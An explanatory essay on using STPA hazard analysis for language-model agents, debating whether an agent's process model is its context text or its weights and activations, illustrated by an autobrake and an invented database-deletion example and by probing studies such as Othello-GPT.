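# Process models and false beliefs when a language model is treated as a controller in hazard analysis

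## Controllers in STPA and how a language-model agent chooses an action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before it is built. Older methods mostly look for components that break and then trace the consequences. STPA also covers accidents in which every part met its specification but the combination was still dangerous. It treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen because a person or program gave a command that was wrong for the conditions, or failed to give a necessary one. In STPA, the decision-maker's picture of the thing it controls is called its process model, and in many such accidents that model was false.

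The standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), which uses an airliner's brakes as its running example. Engineers have since applied the method to reactors, satellites and cars, and recently to language-model agents. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output, for instance by running commands or editing a calendar. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to these agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and keeps the Handbook's definition of a process model.

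That definition doesn't fit a language model well. In ordinary control software, the process model is a set of variables that a programmer named and an analyst can look up. A language model has no such variables, so the analyst has to decide what counts as its process model: the text it receives, the numbers inside the network, or the software and people around it. The choice matters because how an engineer should fix a false belief depends on where the belief came from.

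### The four steps

An STPA begins with losses, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft, or a leak of private data. The analysts then derive hazards from these losses. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from the town. One hazard in the airliner example is that the aircraft slows too little after landing.

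The second step is to draw the control structure. Controllers go above the things they control, with commands running down and feedback running up. A component can be both a controller and a controlled process, as a flight computer is when it commands the brakes and takes commands from the crew. An arrow means only that the design provides a way to send the command or feedback, not that the receiver will obey or that the feedback will be accurate.

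In the third step the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in particular conditions and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen:

- The controller withholds a command that safety requires, so that the brakes stay off during the landing run.
- It gives a command that it should not have given, such as braking during a normal take-off.
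- It gives a suitable command too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard against it already exists. Pilots can brake by hand if the automatic system does nothing, but STPA is based on the worst case, in which they may not brake in time.

The fourth step produces loss scenarios, which describe what could cause a loss. Some describe why a sound command is not carried out correctly, for example because a valve sticks or a wire is loose. Others explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, and these explanations involve the controller's process model.

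### The control loop, with the autobrake as the example

In STPA, a control loop consists of a controller, a controlled process, the control actions the controller sends to the process, and the feedback it receives. The controller contains a process model and a control algorithm. The process model holds the controller's beliefs about the process and about anything else that bears on its decisions. The control algorithm is the rule that selects an action given those beliefs and the other inputs. "Belief" is a technical term here and makes no claim about minds. It has roughly its ordinary meaning when the controller is a pilot and means a stored value when the controller is a computer.

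In the airliner's brake computer, the autobrake function is responsible for applying the brakes automatically after landing or when the crew abandons a take-off. To do that, it needs a belief about whether the aircraft has landed, which in turn requires feedback, for example from switches that register weight on the wheels. A second function, anti-skid, pulses the brakes when the wheels start to slide. It needs a belief about whether the aircraft is skidding, which it gets from wheel speeds and a motion sensor. Leveson and Thomas recommend designing in this order, from responsibility to belief to sensor. An engineer who starts from the available sensors can easily leave a necessary belief without any source.

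Suppose the crew has armed the autobrake and the aircraft is rolling down the runway after touchdown, but the autobrake does not brake. The controller believes the aircraft has stopped because the wheel-speed signal briefly read zero. The signal can read zero while anti-skid is working, because a wheel may stop turning for a moment even though the aircraft is moving fast. The aircraft therefore decelerates too little on landing, which is the hazard from step one.

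No component has to fail in this example. The decision rule is reasonable, since a stationary aircraft does not need its autobrake. The error is inferring that the aircraft is not moving because its wheels are not turning. The Handbook's generic loop has no separate box for that inference. Its appendix on automated controllers gives the control algorithm two jobs, choosing actions and keeping the internal models up to date. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, instead divides the controller into interpretation of inputs, process model and decision-making. In that version, the autobrake's error lies in interpretation, which produces the false belief that the decision is based on.

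### Four causes of a flawed process model

A process-model flaw is a mismatch between the controller's beliefs and reality. Leveson and Thomas give four causes of such flaws. The examples below are also theirs, though they did not use all of them to illustrate these causes.

1. *The controller receives incorrect information.* In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during descent, and the jolt produced false touchdown signals. The software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.
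2. *The controller receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it.* The autobrake's zero wheel speed belongs here. A controller may also ignore good information because it is busy or switched off, or because its process model has no place to record the fact.
3. *The information arrives late or never.* In another autobrake scenario the controller still holds the belief that the aircraft is in the air. On a wet runway the wheels can skim over the water without spinning up, and no touchdown signal comes. Filtering of the signal can delay it too.
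4. *The information that the controller needs does not exist in the design.* Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce the dip, so the pilots pressed longer and harder than they needed to.

These causes overlap, even though they are numbered separately. Leveson and Thomas classify the autobrake case as misinterpretation, but shortly afterwards they list zero speed from locked wheels as a sensor fault in which the report is correct but misleading. Both classifications are defensible, but they lead to different repairs. An engineer who blames the interpretation will rewrite the rule that turns a zero reading into "stopped", while one who blames the sensor will add a better source, such as a direct measurement of the aircraft's motion.

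A controller's beliefs may concern the present state of the process, its earlier and likely future states, what the process can do, and how it responds to commands. The tuning constants of a PID controller, a common type of feedback regulator, also count as beliefs about dynamics, and wrong ones can make the process unstable. Other beliefs concern the sensors, the actuators and the other controllers in the system, including which controller is currently in charge.

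Beliefs about the controller's own past actions deserve particular attention because a controller may record a command as carried out once it has issued it. The autobrake, for example, might not issue a brake command because it has recorded an earlier one as carried out. Leveson and Thomas treat this as a flaw in the control algorithm in one place and as a flaw in updating the process model in another, so even for conventional software, where to draw the line between the two is partly up to the analyst.

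Default values can also make a process model wrong. TCAS, the device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, so if a pilot restarts it in flight, its process model is wrong from the start. Thomas therefore asks what the starting value of each belief is, and then whether the belief fails to update, updates wrongly, updates at the wrong time or stops updating too soon.

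A scenario that involves a flawed process model therefore has to include the reason for the flaw. Leveson and Thomas warn against stopping at "flawed process model", since the phrase alone gives an engineer nothing to fix.

### Why unsafe control actions leave beliefs out

The complete statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the way the action is unsafe, the command, the conditions, and a link to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call the fourth part the "context". Because that word means something else for language models, "actual conditions" is the safer term. It also expresses the rule that this part must state the conditions that actually hold and leave out what the controller believes.

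The Handbook illustrates the rule with the brakes. It is correct to write that the autobrake provides the brake command during a normal take-off, but not that it does so when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing, because the false belief is a possible cause of the unsafe action and causes belong to step four.

Including a false belief in the statement of an unsafe action rules out other causes before anyone has looked for them. The brakes might come on during take-off because of a coding error, an electrical fault or an order from another controller. Including the belief also causes problems in the next step, when the analysts turn each unsafe action into a constraint. Engineers can design and test for "The autobrake must not brake during a normal take-off", but "The autobrake must not brake when it wrongly believes that the aircraft is landing" is not much use, because the controller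 cannot distinguish a false belief from a true one.

A related mistake is to give the outcome instead of the conditions, as in "provides the brake command, resulting in a collision". The reader learns that the action was bad but not when to avoid it.

### One turn of an agent

When the controller is an agent, its decisions come from a loop between the model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. Much of the literature calls the scaffold a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and scaffold together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in detail for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single pass through the loop goes as follows.

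The scaffold first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one call. In Codex this includes general instructions, tool descriptions, a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions the user keeps on file, and a message giving the current working directory. The user's request comes last. Software then converts the context into tokens, the word fragments that the network processes as numbers.

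The network turns the tokens into a probability distribution over possible outputs. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the standard formula as

$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

Here $C$ is the context, $Y$ is an output made of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, which are numbers fixed by training and the same on every call. The formula builds up the probability of the whole output one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the context and the tokens before it. The serving software samples from this distribution, so the same context can yield different outputs.

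The output is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call. In Bolin's example the call asks for the contents of a file. At this point the tool call is still only text in an agreed format. As Guo and colleagues stress, a proposed call is not yet an executed action: the scaffold has to check it and dispatch it, and it can also refuse. If it runs the call, it appends both the call and the result to the context and queries the model again. The old context is then an exact prefix of the new one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBridge*, put this step in one line:

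$$H_{t+1} = H_t \cup \{a_t, o_t\}$$

The new history $H_{t+1}$ is the old history plus the latest action $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$ that came back.

In STPA's terms, the tool call is the control action and the tool result is the feedback. The controlled process is whatever the tools act on, such as a file system, a calendar or a database.

### Why no declared state variable appears

An analyst who goes through this loop looking for the equivalent of the autobrake's "aircraft has stopped" will not find it. *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, has a notation that makes the gap easy to see. It separates the state of the environment, $s$, from the model's context, $c$. The agent's output $\tau$ comes from the context alone, and the tool call $a(\tau)$ inside it then acts on the environment:

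$$\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c), \qquad (s', o, r) \sim \mathcal{E}(s, a(\tau))$$

The environment $\mathcal{E}$ returns a new state $s'$, an observation $o$ and, during training, a reward $r$. The true state appears only in the second expression. The first expression, which describes the choice of action, contains the weights and the context. The weights are the same for every user and every call, so they cannot record which database a particular connection currently leads to. The context is a long sequence of tokens with no slot reserved for any given fact. The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes the context, but no programmer assigned any of them to represent which database the connection leads to.

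The model also keeps no private record between calls. Bolin explains that Codex keeps its requests stateless and sends the conversation again each time. The provider may reuse earlier computation to save money, but only where the beginning of the new context is identical to that of the old one.

Scaffolds do have ordinary variables, and Codex stores the working directory in one, but the model receives the value as text. When the directory changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a new message and leaves the earlier one in place, partly because editing it would waste the stored computation. The context then contains both the old working directory and the new one, whereas a conventional program would have overwritten the old value.

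The context can also change without any change in the world. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent what has happened so far. *FOCUS* describes the same operation, called compaction, and notes that it does not change the task environment.

This is a convention of agent design, and designers can depart from it. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) observe that agents commonly use the whole interaction history as a stand-in for state. They replaced the history with the output of a small program that computes the next state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The program's variables and update rules can be inspected. On two suites of simulated household and science tasks, it cut the model's average input by up to 71% and 57%, and they detected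 no systematic change in success (a difference of +1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3). An agent built this way has declared state variables, which would help an analyst, but these are part of the scaffold. The model still receives their values as text and samples its answer from a distribution.

Leaving the process model blank is also hard to justify. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives four conditions for control that go back to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to find out the system's state, and have or contain a model of the system. On this account, if an agent controls anything, something in or around it serves as that model.

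### A maintenance agent and the wrong database

In this invented example, a company has a production customer database, which its live services use, and a test copy, where engineers try things out. An engineer asks a maintenance agent to clear out the records marked "test". The agent has one tool that runs a query and returns rows, and another that deletes the rows matching a condition and returns the number deleted. The engineer means the test copy, but the scaffold has opened a connection to production, where the accounts of real customers in a trial programme are also marked "test". The agent issues the delete command, and the scaffold runs it.

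| Part of the loop | Autobrake | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | Wheels and brakes | The database behind the connection |
| Control action | Brake | Delete the matching records |
| Feedback | Wheel speed, weight on wheels | Query results, number of rows deleted |
| Belief that matters | Whether the aircraft has stopped | Which database the connection reaches |
| Where the belief is | A variable in the software | No declared variable |

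The loss is that customers lose their data. The hazard is that the production database lacks records on which live services depend. The unsafe control action, correctly written, is:

*The maintenance agent provides the delete command for records marked "test" while its connection leads to the production database.*

An incorrect version would be:

*The maintenance agent provides the delete command when it believes that it is connected to the test copy.*

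The incorrect version describes what the agent should do, since its job is to delete test records from the test copy and the sentence leaves out that the belief is false. Adding "wrongly" would not be enough, because the sentence would still not cover an agent that deletes the records even though its context makes clear that the connection leads to production. For a language model, that case needs to be investigated separately.

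Two other types of unsafe action also apply. The agent might issue the delete command too early, before a backup has finished, or it might fail to delete test records that contain somebody's real personal details. Stopping an action too soon doesn't apply, because the delete command is a single event with no duration.

An analyst can therefore complete steps one to three without deciding what an agent's process model is. The connection setting and the log of tool calls are enough to establish whether the unsafe action took place. The scaffold can enforce the matching constraint, that the agent must not delete these records over a production connection, by refusing the call. Doshi and colleagues use a similar method, which also requires no finding about the agent's beliefs. They start with what people value, identify possible losses and the behaviour that could cause them, and then derive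 rules on tool calls that software outside the agent enforces. Their example is a calendar agent that could overwrite or delete important events, or disclose a medical appointment in an email to colleagues.

In step four, the natural first line of a loss scenario for the maintenance agent is "the agent believes that the connection leads to the test copy". The analyst must then decide what would make that sentence true before explaining how the false belief arose. With the autobrake, the analyst could simply name the variable that held the false value and the signal that set it.

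## The view that the process model is the text the model is given

The simplest answer is that the agent believes the connection leads to the test copy when its context states or implies this. The context might name the test copy as the connected database, or the engineer's request might mention the test copy while nothing else in the context contradicts it. The process model is then the text, and a process-model flaw is text that does not match reality.

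### Why the text is a strong candidate

The argument for this view starts from what can change between one call and the next. Since the weights are fixed and the model keeps no record of earlier calls, only the context can differ. As *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this is true even of chat products that appear to remember a conversation. The choice of an action is therefore a sample from a distribution that depends only on the context:

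$$a \sim \pi(a \mid c)$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution over actions $a$ that the weights define for a context $c$. Suppose the maintenance agent receives an identical context on two days, but its connection leads to the test copy on Monday and to production on Tuesday. It is equally likely to issue the delete command on both days. Sampling may still produce a deletion on only one day, but not because the databases differ. The agent can respond to that difference only if something in the text reveals it.

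The view is also convenient because engineers can log the context of every call, read it after an accident and edit it. They can insert a line that names the production database, rerun the call a hundred times and count the deletions without knowing how the network works inside.

The argument covers only beliefs about the present situation. In STPA, a process model also includes beliefs about how the process responds to commands. An agent may "know" from training that a deletion is permanent, even if its context doesn't include that fact.

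Safety analysts seem to imply this view rather than state it. Doshi and colleagues point out that tool outputs often go into the context, where they can influence all later reasoning, but do not assign the model a process model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* comes closer when it compares two AI monitors that check a coding agent's work. One receives the prompt and the agent's response, while the other receives only the response and therefore "has a narrower process model". This wording makes sense if the process model depends on the text the monitor receives, though the paper's formal definition refers to beliefs. Agent builders go further in practice. According to *NeSyFS* (2026), many agent designs use the interaction history as a substitute for the hidden state of the environment and assume it is adequate.

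### Secrets that a model has not written down

If the argument is right, a model should be unable to hold on to a new fact that is missing from its context. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that the model had thought of a number, they asked whether it was, say, 4. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. A player who has settled on a number and answers honestly will say yes to exactly one of them, so the ten probabilities of a "yes" should add up to 1:

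$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{is it } i\,?) = 1$$

For eleven of the models the total was 0.05 or less, because they answered "no" to almost everything. A few totals were close to 1, including 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But that model's total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and dropped to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so it had not settled on a number either. Its "yes" answers clustered on seven, which it accepted in 89.5% of trials when the randomness of sampling was turned almost all the way down. A preference for seven that exists before the game begins comes from training, and the model could show it without storing anything during the conversation.

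Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove the limitation in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, a host chooses a secret word and a player guesses its letters. Suppose the conversation fits both "cart" and "card", and the player guesses T. The host should reveal a T only if the secret word is "cart". A model that receives only the public conversation has the same distribution of replies whichever word it chose, so it cannot be reliably right in both cases. The proof applies however capable the model is, but it assumes that the secret varies between games, because a model that always chose "cart" could reply correctly from the conversation alone.

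They also tested four open-weight models, with 50 games for each model and method. After four turns they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they named one of five candidates that fit the game so far and asked whether it was the secret word. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. With only the public conversation, the models passed in 2% to 12% of games. With four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve past conversation, they passed in 0% to 14%. The researchers then had the software make the model write a new private note each turn, replacing the previous one, and include that note in the next prompt. With the note, which typically took fewer than 100 tokens, the models passed in 76% to 100% of games.

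Models were less reliable when the software left the timing of note updates to them. Qwen3-32B, one of the smaller models, passed 92% of the time when the software forced an update and 12% when it did not.

These results support the text view, provided that "text" includes what the model writes for itself. In another experiment that also supports this, Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and then apply a series of shuffles and removals, arranged so that the last remaining number always equals one set aside earlier. Most models that answered directly got a match in fewer than 6% of 150 trials. DeepSeek-V3's match rate rose from 2.7% to 32% when it was asked to reason step by step in writing, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning by default, matched every time. Baldelli and colleagues note that standard chat interfaces discard such reasoning between turns. An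 investigator who has only the visible conversation may therefore lack the text in which the agent worked out which database it was using.

### A history is evidence for a belief

Control theory has a standard way to describe a controller that cannot observe the whole state of its process, called a partially observable Markov decision process. The controller's belief is a probability for each possible state, given everything it has done and observed:

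$$b_t(s) = P(S_t = s \mid h_t)$$

The history $h_t$ contains the actions and observations up to time $t$, and the belief $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the process is in state $s$ at that time. A controller with the right belief can act optimally without keeping the history. But the history does not contain the belief, which has to be calculated from it using assumptions about how the process behaves and how reliable the observations are.

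A textbook problem shows the difference. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. It is also 0.85 after the sequence left, right, left, because a left and a right cancel out. At 0.85, opening the right-hand door would lose 6.5 points on average, so it is better to listen again. After two sounds from the left and none from the right, the probability is 0.97, and opening the right-hand door would gain 6.7 points on average.

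Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that a language model can treat equivalent histories differently. "Left" and "left, right, left" justify the same belief, but they are different texts, so the model may assign different probabilities to its actions after each. On this argument, the context is closer to the controller's input than to its process model. Thomas's version of the control loop has an interpretation step between the input and the process model.

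Chattopadhayay and Halder's experiment gives the argument a little support. GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games when separate software calculated the probability and put it in the prompt. It chose the safe door in 32 of 40 when it kept a summary of its belief in its own words, which was no better than when it had only the latest observation. With either the summary or only the latest observation, it opened a door on the first turn of every game. However, the version with the calculated probability succeeded in only 21 of 25 games in another run, and on a larger task, a simulated attack on a computer network, the three versions' scores were too close to distinguish. The experiment also did not include an agent that received the full history, which is the most important comparison for this argument.

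### Agents that write out their state

Engineers can narrow the gap between evidence and belief by making the model write its belief down. In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this at every step. In a single call, the model decides whether to keep the last observation, writes which stage of the task it has reached, and then chooses an action. The next call receives the user's request, the current stage, the actions already tried in that stage, the actions available, the latest observation and any earlier ones the model saved, but not the full history.

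Across eight simulated environments, Jiang and colleagues' model completed 81.0% of tasks, against 65.4% for the best earlier method trained on the same collection of examples. It averaged 9.5 steps, compared with 13.0 for another earlier method. Part of this gain came from improving the actions in the training examples, rather than from writing the state out. In a household environment, of two models trained on the same improved actions, the one that received the full history completed 84.5% of tasks. The one with the written state completed 90.0%, using about half as much input.

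A written state is the closest equivalent a hazard analyst has to the autobrake's variable. Before every deletion, the maintenance agent's software could require the agent to write down which database is connected and the source of that information. If the agent wrote "test copy, according to the engineer's request", a reviewer could tell that the belief came from the request, not from the connection itself. The software could also compare the named database with the connection setting and block the deletion if they differed.

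A written state can still leave out uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues point out that the state in *PABU* is not a probability estimate. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes agent memories more broadly, because they tend to record a single conclusion from partial evidence and lose the uncertainty. An agent that wrote "probably the test copy" would have a reason in its notes to check before deleting, but one that wrote "test copy" would not.

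### Text that is present and goes unused

The text view has trouble explaining cases where the context is correct and the model acts as if it were not. Huang and colleagues found a clear case using a version of Twenty Questions. A model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. A trial failed as soon as the answers ruled out every object on the researchers' list. GPT-4o passed 13.5% of 200 trials. The researchers then named the object at every question and supplied the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties, so the model should only have needed to look up two entries per question. GPT-4o still passed only 27.5% of trials.

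They read the improvement as confirmation that the main difficulty was holding an unwritten object in mind. They may be right, but only 27.5% of trials passed even when the text included both the object and the rankings. The test is strict because one contradiction ends a trial, so about one contradiction in 200 questions would produce that pass rate. That is still a high rate of contradiction for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. Supplying the rankings without naming the object lowered the pass rate to 3%, so adding true and relevant text doesn't always help.

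The length of the context is also a problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. As the input grew, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. It also fell when the extra material was only blank space, and when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens so the models could attend only to the relevant ones. Asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem helped. An agent's context grows with every tool result, so a line naming the production database may have less effect after two hours of work than at the start.

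A model's performance also depends on how information arrives. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), average performance fell from 90% when models received instructions all at once to 65% when the same instructions were split over several turns, and models that made a mistake tended not to recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes that paper's explanation and attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how the model interprets them, made worse by simulated users who never corrected a mistaken assumption. Rewriting the input to make the user's intent explicit recovered much of the loss.

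That reply gives the text view some support, because editing the text fixed the problem. A defender could also argue that the two contexts were not really equivalent, since a conversation over several turns contains the model's own earlier mistakes. But both contexts contained the user's complete instructions. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may overlook less, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents.

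How such failures are classified matters for STPA. Suppose the context states that the connection leads to production and the agent deletes the records anyway. If the context is the process model, the process model was correct and the fault must be in the control algorithm. This excludes one of the causes that Leveson and Thomas list, in which a controller receives correct information but misinterprets or ignores it. On this view, a tool result becomes part of the process model by definition once the scaffold adds it to the context, even if it has no effect on what the agent does.

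A context can also contain contradictions, for example when Codex leaves an old working directory in the conversation and adds the new one below it. The text alone does not show which one the model will act on, but an engineer can find out by editing one line at a time and rerunning the call. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes the records in 42 of 100 runs without the line that names production, and in 40 of 100 runs with it. The correct information was in the context but made almost no difference to the decision, so it would be odd to call that information the agent's belief.

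## The view that the process model lies in the network's weights and activations

A second answer is that the agent's beliefs are inside the network. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write that an AI controller's process model is its understanding of how the controlled process works, which comes from pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, and the other two stages adjust the network afterwards. All three change the weights, so on this definition the network has its process model before it receives any context.

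This definition covers how a process behaves but not its current state. A pilot learns in training that a wet runway lengthens the landing roll, but has to find out before each landing whether the runway is wet. Under this definition, a maintenance agent that is right about databases in general but wrong about which one it is connected to has no process-model flaw. The paper's glossary keeps the Handbook's broader definition, which would include the agent's belief about its connection.

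Barrett and colleagues leave automated AI controllers out of scope, so they don't have to choose between the two. In the systems they analyse, people are the controllers and the AI is part of the system being controlled. The process-model flaws Barrett and colleagues list are therefore human ones, such as underestimating what an AI can do.

### General knowledge and the present situation

To apply the view to an agent, an analyst has to add the missing half. There are two halves because a good predictor must learn how a process works and then infer from its observations which state the process is in, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*.

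One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who knows this pattern still has to work out where they are in it. After seeing "01", they can be sure that the random digit comes next. After seeing "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is 50% in both cases, so a single prediction doesn't reveal which belief they hold.

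The rule for updating such a belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is a row of probabilities, one for each state the process might be in. The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of producing the symbol $x$ while moving from one state to another. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In a language model, the counterpart of $T$ would be in the weights, because it is the same for every context. The counterpart of $\eta$ depends on the context, so it could only be in the activations.

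The Handbook counts beliefs about how the process behaves and beliefs about its current state as parts of a process model, but errors in the two need different fixes. If the maintenance agent treats deletions as reversible, an engineer can train it further or state in every context that they are permanent. If it mistakes production for the test copy, the engineer has to improve the information it receives about the connection, or find out why that information had no effect.

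### Reading a state from activations

To look for a state in the activations, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, separately from the network. An analyst would build a probe for the maintenance agent as follows.

1. Write a few thousand contexts, in varied wording, that correctly indicate which database is connected. Label each one "production" or "test copy".
2. Run each context through the model without changing its weights. Record the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the tool call.
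3. Train the probe on most of the recordings to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining recordings, and compare this with guessing and with a probe on an untrained network.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation in the list $h$ by a number from a list $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{production} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

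The analyst can then run the model on a misleading context. If the probe outputs "test copy" while the model is connected to production, that is evidence of a process-model flaw.

A more elaborate probe may work out some facts itself instead of reading them from the model's activations. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used simple stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the garden, the football is in the garden too, though no sentence states this. Liu tried to read the location of every object, after every sentence, from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time. A more structured decoder, which separately estimated where each person was and who held each object, was right 98.1% of the time. This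 decoder learned how these facts change from sentence to sentence and used a fixed rule to place each held object with its holder. Without the part that learned these changes, the same design was right 46.2% of the time.

The activations were the same each time, so the decoder evidently did much of the tracking. An analyst who took 98.1% as a measure of how well the model tracks objects would overestimate the model's ability.

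### Testing whether the state affects the output

Even an accurate linear probe shows only what information is present in a network, not whether the network uses it, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) note in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the output.

In activation patching, they run the model on two contexts that differ in one fact. Suppose that context $x$ names production and the agent asks for confirmation, while context $x'$ names the test copy and the agent deletes. The researchers run $x'$ again, but at a chosen layer and position they overwrite the activations with those recorded from $x$. They then measure how far the output has moved. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the log-probability of asking for confirmation minus the log-probability of deleting. The normalised effect is

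$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}(x' \text{ with patch}) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}$$

A value near 0 means the patch made no difference. A value near 1 means the agent now behaves as if the context named production, so something in the patched activations affects the decision.

Researchers can also edit the activations directly. They adjust them until the probe reports a different state and let the network continue from there.

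### Board games and fractals

The best-known use of both techniques is Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to continue lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and each move was one of 60 tokens. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% in games with an opening the researchers had removed from the training data, so memorising games can't explain its accuracy.

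They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but a probe with one extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about a quarter of the time.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They had to repeat the edit at every later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

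The linear probes failed because of the labels they used. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe could read the board if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", and that simple vector arithmetic on this representation controlled the model's moves. The network represented the state in different terms from those the first researchers had chosen. A hazard analyst could make the same mistake by looking for a distinction between "production" and "test copy" in a network that doesn't cleanly separate the two but does separate data that is safe to change from data that isn't.

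Shai and colleagues looked for complete probability distributions over hidden states in a network's activations. They trained a small network on the output of a process with three hidden states. The correct beliefs for this process form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal, and the pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input. They also tested a process in which, as with "01" and "10", different beliefs can give the same prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the activations can contain uncertainty about a state, which a written note such as "test copy" leaves out.

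### How larger models keep track of a situation

These networks learned only one process. The evidence is less clear for general-purpose language models, which don't seem to keep an up-to-date copy of the situation as they read.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, a series of operations such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then the start of a sentence about one box. In CodeLlama-13B, they trained probes at the last token before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in that box were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% on objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. When it reached the sentence about one box, the model had assembled that box's contents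 but not the state of all seven boxes.

The autobrake's variable has a value even when no program is using it, but Tang and colleagues' evidence suggests that a language model may have no belief about a particular fact until something in the text requires one. Questioning an agent after an accident is therefore risky. If asked which database it is connected to, the maintenance agent may work out an answer that it had not worked out when it issued the delete command.

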